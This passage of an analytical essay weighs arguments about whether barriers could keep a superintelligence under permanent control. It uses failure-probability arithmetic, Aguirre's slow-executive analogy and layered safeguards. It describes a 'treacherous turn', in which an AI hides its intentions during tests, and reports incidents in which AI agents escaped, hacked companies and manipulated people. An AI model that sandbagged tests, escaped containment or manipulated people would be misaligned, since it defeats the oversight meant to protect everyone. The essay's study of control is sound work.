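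0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

Thirty runs without a change would therefore be good evidence against the claim. The engineers would need about 300 runs to get equally good evidence against a 1 per cent chance, and about three million for a one-in-a-million chance. People would want more confidence than testing alone can give before they trusted a barrier with everyone's lives, which is a reason to combine tests with proofs.

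The system might also hold back during the tests. Hunt and Yampolskiy mention Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI hides its intelligence or intentions until it is too late to stop it. The engineers could reward the system for getting through, but they couldn't be sure it was trying its hardest.

Another difficulty is that the system in the experiment wouldn't be a superintelligence. The engineers could partly deal with this by repeating the test with more capable systems. If the success rate rose from 0 to 2 to 9 per cent over three generations, we should expect the next generation to succeed more often. If it stayed at zero while the systems got much better at other kinds of break-in, that would be some evidence that the barrier doesn't depend on the attacker's lack of intelligence.

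Weaker systems already provide some evidence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents broke loose within OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and began hacking other companies in July. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. If systems far weaker than a superintelligence can escape, we should have little confidence that the barriers companies use would hold one. These incidents are weaker evidence that every barrier people could build would fail, and escaping from a computer system isn't the same as rewriting one's own goals.

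### Only a matter of time?

Menezes expects every barrier to fail eventually. Whether it must depends on how its chance of failing changes from year to year.

If the chance is 1 per cent every year, the barrier has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 years (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. Over a long enough period, failure is practically certain. But if the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, the yearly chances add up to

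1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2 per cent.

The total chance of failure never passes about 2 per cent, however long the machine runs.

More generally, let pₙ be the chance that the barrier fails in year n, given that it has survived until then. Its chance of surviving N years is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

If every yearly chance of failure is below 1, eventual failure is certain exactly when those chances add up to infinity. Because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), the chance of survival is at most e raised to minus their sum, which shrinks to zero as the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the chances after some year add up to less than a half. A barrier has some chance of reaching that year, and if it does, it is more likely than not to last for ever.

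A falling risk isn't always enough, because it may fall too slowly:

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of failing within 100 years | Chance of ever failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | 100% |
| 1/(99 + n) in year n, so 1% at first and 0.5% a century later | 50% | 100% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 2% | 2% |

If the machine becomes more intelligent while people improve their defences, the yearly risk that the barrier fails rises or falls depending on which effect is larger. Suppose that each year the machine's progress multiplies this risk by 1.5 and repairs multiply it by 0.4. Together they multiply it by 0.6, so a risk that starts at 1 per cent adds up to at most 2.5 per cent over all time. If repairs multiply the risk only by 0.7, the combined factor is 1.05, so the risk grows each year and the barrier will eventually fail.

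People can repair only the flaws they find, and a machine that keeps getting more intelligent will probably find more of them. Menezes's prediction would be plausible if people had to keep up with it unaided, but they might do better with help from other machines. If no attack can work, the yearly chance of success is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by 1.5 every year.

A barrier's survival can also be evidence that it is sound. Suppose a barrier has a 50 per cent chance of having a flaw, and that if it has one, the machine has a 10 per cent chance of exploiting it each year. The chance of failure in the first year is 5 per cent. After 20 years without a failure, the chance that there is a flaw has fallen to about 11 per cent, so the chance of failure in the next year is only about 1 per cent. Measured from the start, the chance that the barrier ever fails is only 50 per cent, even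 if nobody repairs it. This reasoning doesn't work if the machine may be waiting for a better moment, because 20 years without a failure would then be much weaker evidence.

### A perpetual safety machine

*Why They Disagree* used language models to reconstruct the arguments of people interviewed on a podcast. In its reconstruction, Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and calls it a perpetual safety machine.

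Physicists can reject any design for a perpetual motion machine without examining it, because such a machine would break the laws of thermodynamics. Yampolskiy would have an equally general argument if there were a law that every barrier must eventually fail. But he doesn't identify such a law, and it doesn't follow from the arithmetic of repeated risk. A barrier also only has to last as long as the machine it holds, and thermodynamics gives us good reason to expect the machine to wear out too.

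Yampolskiy argues more specifically that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code outside itself, so no guarantee about its properties will last. This is a serious problem if the machine can write programs to other computers. Otherwise, the argument holds only if the machine could persuade the people who read its output to copy code for it. "Always" is therefore too strong, and the argument needs a claim about what the machine has access to.

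The same paper contrasts Yampolskiy's view with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects countermeasures to keep up. LeCun thinks people will have AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter does. The paper finds that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and about how bad extinction would be. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. If the premise were true by definition, LeCun's mistake would be about the meaning of a word, but the two seem to understand each other.

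### The slow chief executive

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligence would absorb human power instead of granting it, and that meaningful control over it is "essentially unattainable". He defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand the system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

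This standard differs from Menezes's. If designers burned a utility function into a chip that neither they nor the machine could alter, and the chip worked, it would refute Menezes's premise. But the designers would still lack meaningful control in Aguirre's sense, because they couldn't modify the goals either. Aguirre's conclusion could therefore be true even if Menezes's premise is false.

He offers three lines of argument:

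1. Control is adversarial, and people would lose a conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable, whatever constraints it started with.
2. Even if the machine's goals matched ours perfectly, its speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control either impossible or meaningless.
3. Competition between developers, economic pressure to delegate and the possibility that AI will spread by itself all undermine attempts to build strong controls.

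The first argument is closest to Menezes's premise and has the same weakness. It assumes that the constraints leave the machine some way to win, which a defender of barriers denies.

Aguirre illustrates the second with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of the company. Clark (2025) finds the analogy quite persuasive, and explains in *Import AI 435* that several working weeks pass at the company while the executive sleeps. Even well-meaning staff find ways to make decisions without someone who is hardly ever available.

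The analogy gives a good reason to doubt any safeguard that needs people to approve each decision. If the executive takes one day to answer, the company waits 50 days. But some limits don't require the executive to do anything. If the company's bank refuses all payments above a million pounds, it will refuse them however slow the executive is. The staff could ask the bank to change the rule, and the executive might agree as the delays became more expensive, but that would show only that people chose to remove the barrier, not that it couldn't hold.

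Aguirre's third argument is about such choices, and it seems the most convincing of the three. Companies racing each other have reasons to give a machine more access and to skip slow checks. We can investigate this by looking at how companies behave, without knowing everything a superintelligence could do. The argument supports a narrower claim, that the barriers people are *likely* to build under present conditions will fail.

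Aguirre seems to accept this limit on the conclusion. He allows that formally verified systems might lead to a controlled superintelligence if developers took extreme care and expanded the systems' capabilities gradually, but he says this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices. His case therefore specifies the system (a superintelligence from the present race), its access (the wide autonomy that competition encourages), and the barrier (the controls that developers are likely to adopt), but it includes no numerical probability or definite period.

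*The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, also makes a conditional claim. It says that MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if people develop smarter-than-human AI this decade. Yet Yudkowsky has said, in a remark Yampolskiy quotes, that he would feel "very relaxed" about eventually solving the control problem if people had 200 years and no penalty for failing. The meaning of "superintelligence" won't change in 200 years, so his pessimism must be about how much time people have and how many mistakes they can recover from.

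### Predicting a machine for a trillion years

Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that to control a superintelligence, people must be able to explain its choices, predict them, and verify those explanations and predictions. Current AI systems are black boxes, so people can't explain their choices. People can't predict a superintelligence's choices either, much as a weaker player can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves. Without explanations and predictions, they have nothing to verify.

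This is a reasonable objection to a plan that depends on understanding the machine's thoughts. But people can sometimes rule out a result without predicting what the machine will try, as with the fifteen puzzle.

The essay also answers two common suggestions: programming the machine to be benevolent and unplugging it. Its reply to the first is that a superintelligence could reprogram itself or persuade humans to do so. The claim that it could reprogram itself assumes Menezes's premise. The claim that it could persuade humans is more convincing, because people clearly can change a machine's program and can be manipulated. The essay's reply to the second suggestion is that AI will run in the cloud in many copies. This is a fairly plausible forecast of how companies will deploy AI, but they could choose to deploy it differently.

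Hunt and Yampolskiy base their time period on the philosopher Toby Ord's view that we must consider humanity's entire future, perhaps trillions of years. This makes the claim much easier to defend. Few people would call a barrier hopeless if it had a constant one-in-a-billion chance of failing each year, but it would have a 63 per cent chance of failing within a billion years. A barrier with a 1 per cent yearly chance of failing has the same chance of failing within a century.

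They also reject merely probabilistic confidence, although they say we have nothing better even for mathematicians' proofs and engineers' software. If so, no evidence could satisfy them. Someone may reasonably demand extraordinary confidence before building a machine that could kill everyone, and may conclude that nobody should build it. But that conclusion is about which risks are acceptable, and it doesn't show that the barrier has a high chance of failing.

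### Control at different levels

If a superintelligence rewrote its goals, people might still keep other kinds of control. Chin and colleagues point out that control comes in levels, and that losing it at a lower, less crucial level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Control is also relative to a person or group, so one group may keep control of a situation in which another has lost it. A laboratory that has lost control of its machine's goals may still be able to switch the machine off. If the laboratory can't, the rest of the world may still be able to secure its food supply.

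Extra levels help most if they fail independently. Suppose that a lock on the utility function, a block on network access and an emergency switch each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 per cent. But if the lock's failure raises the chance of each later failure to 90 per cent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 per cent.

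Rost gives a reason to worry about the less favourable case. Checks on an institution normally work independently, but Rost argues they begin to fail together when the institution is vastly more capable than its overseers, because each check depends on the overseers understanding what is happening. This would apply to three safeguards that all relied on the same operators, but much less to a read-only chip, a missing network cable and a timer that cuts the power after 30 days, since none of these needs anyone to understand the machine.

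People can also lose control without any machine breaking through a barrier. Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below superintelligence can cause this just by disrupting the things people depend on. A trading program that never changes its own code could still contribute to a crash that costs people their savings. Preventing self-modification therefore solves only part of the problem for anyone worried about losing control of what matters to them. Anyone using a version of the claim to support that worry has to say who would lose control, and of what.
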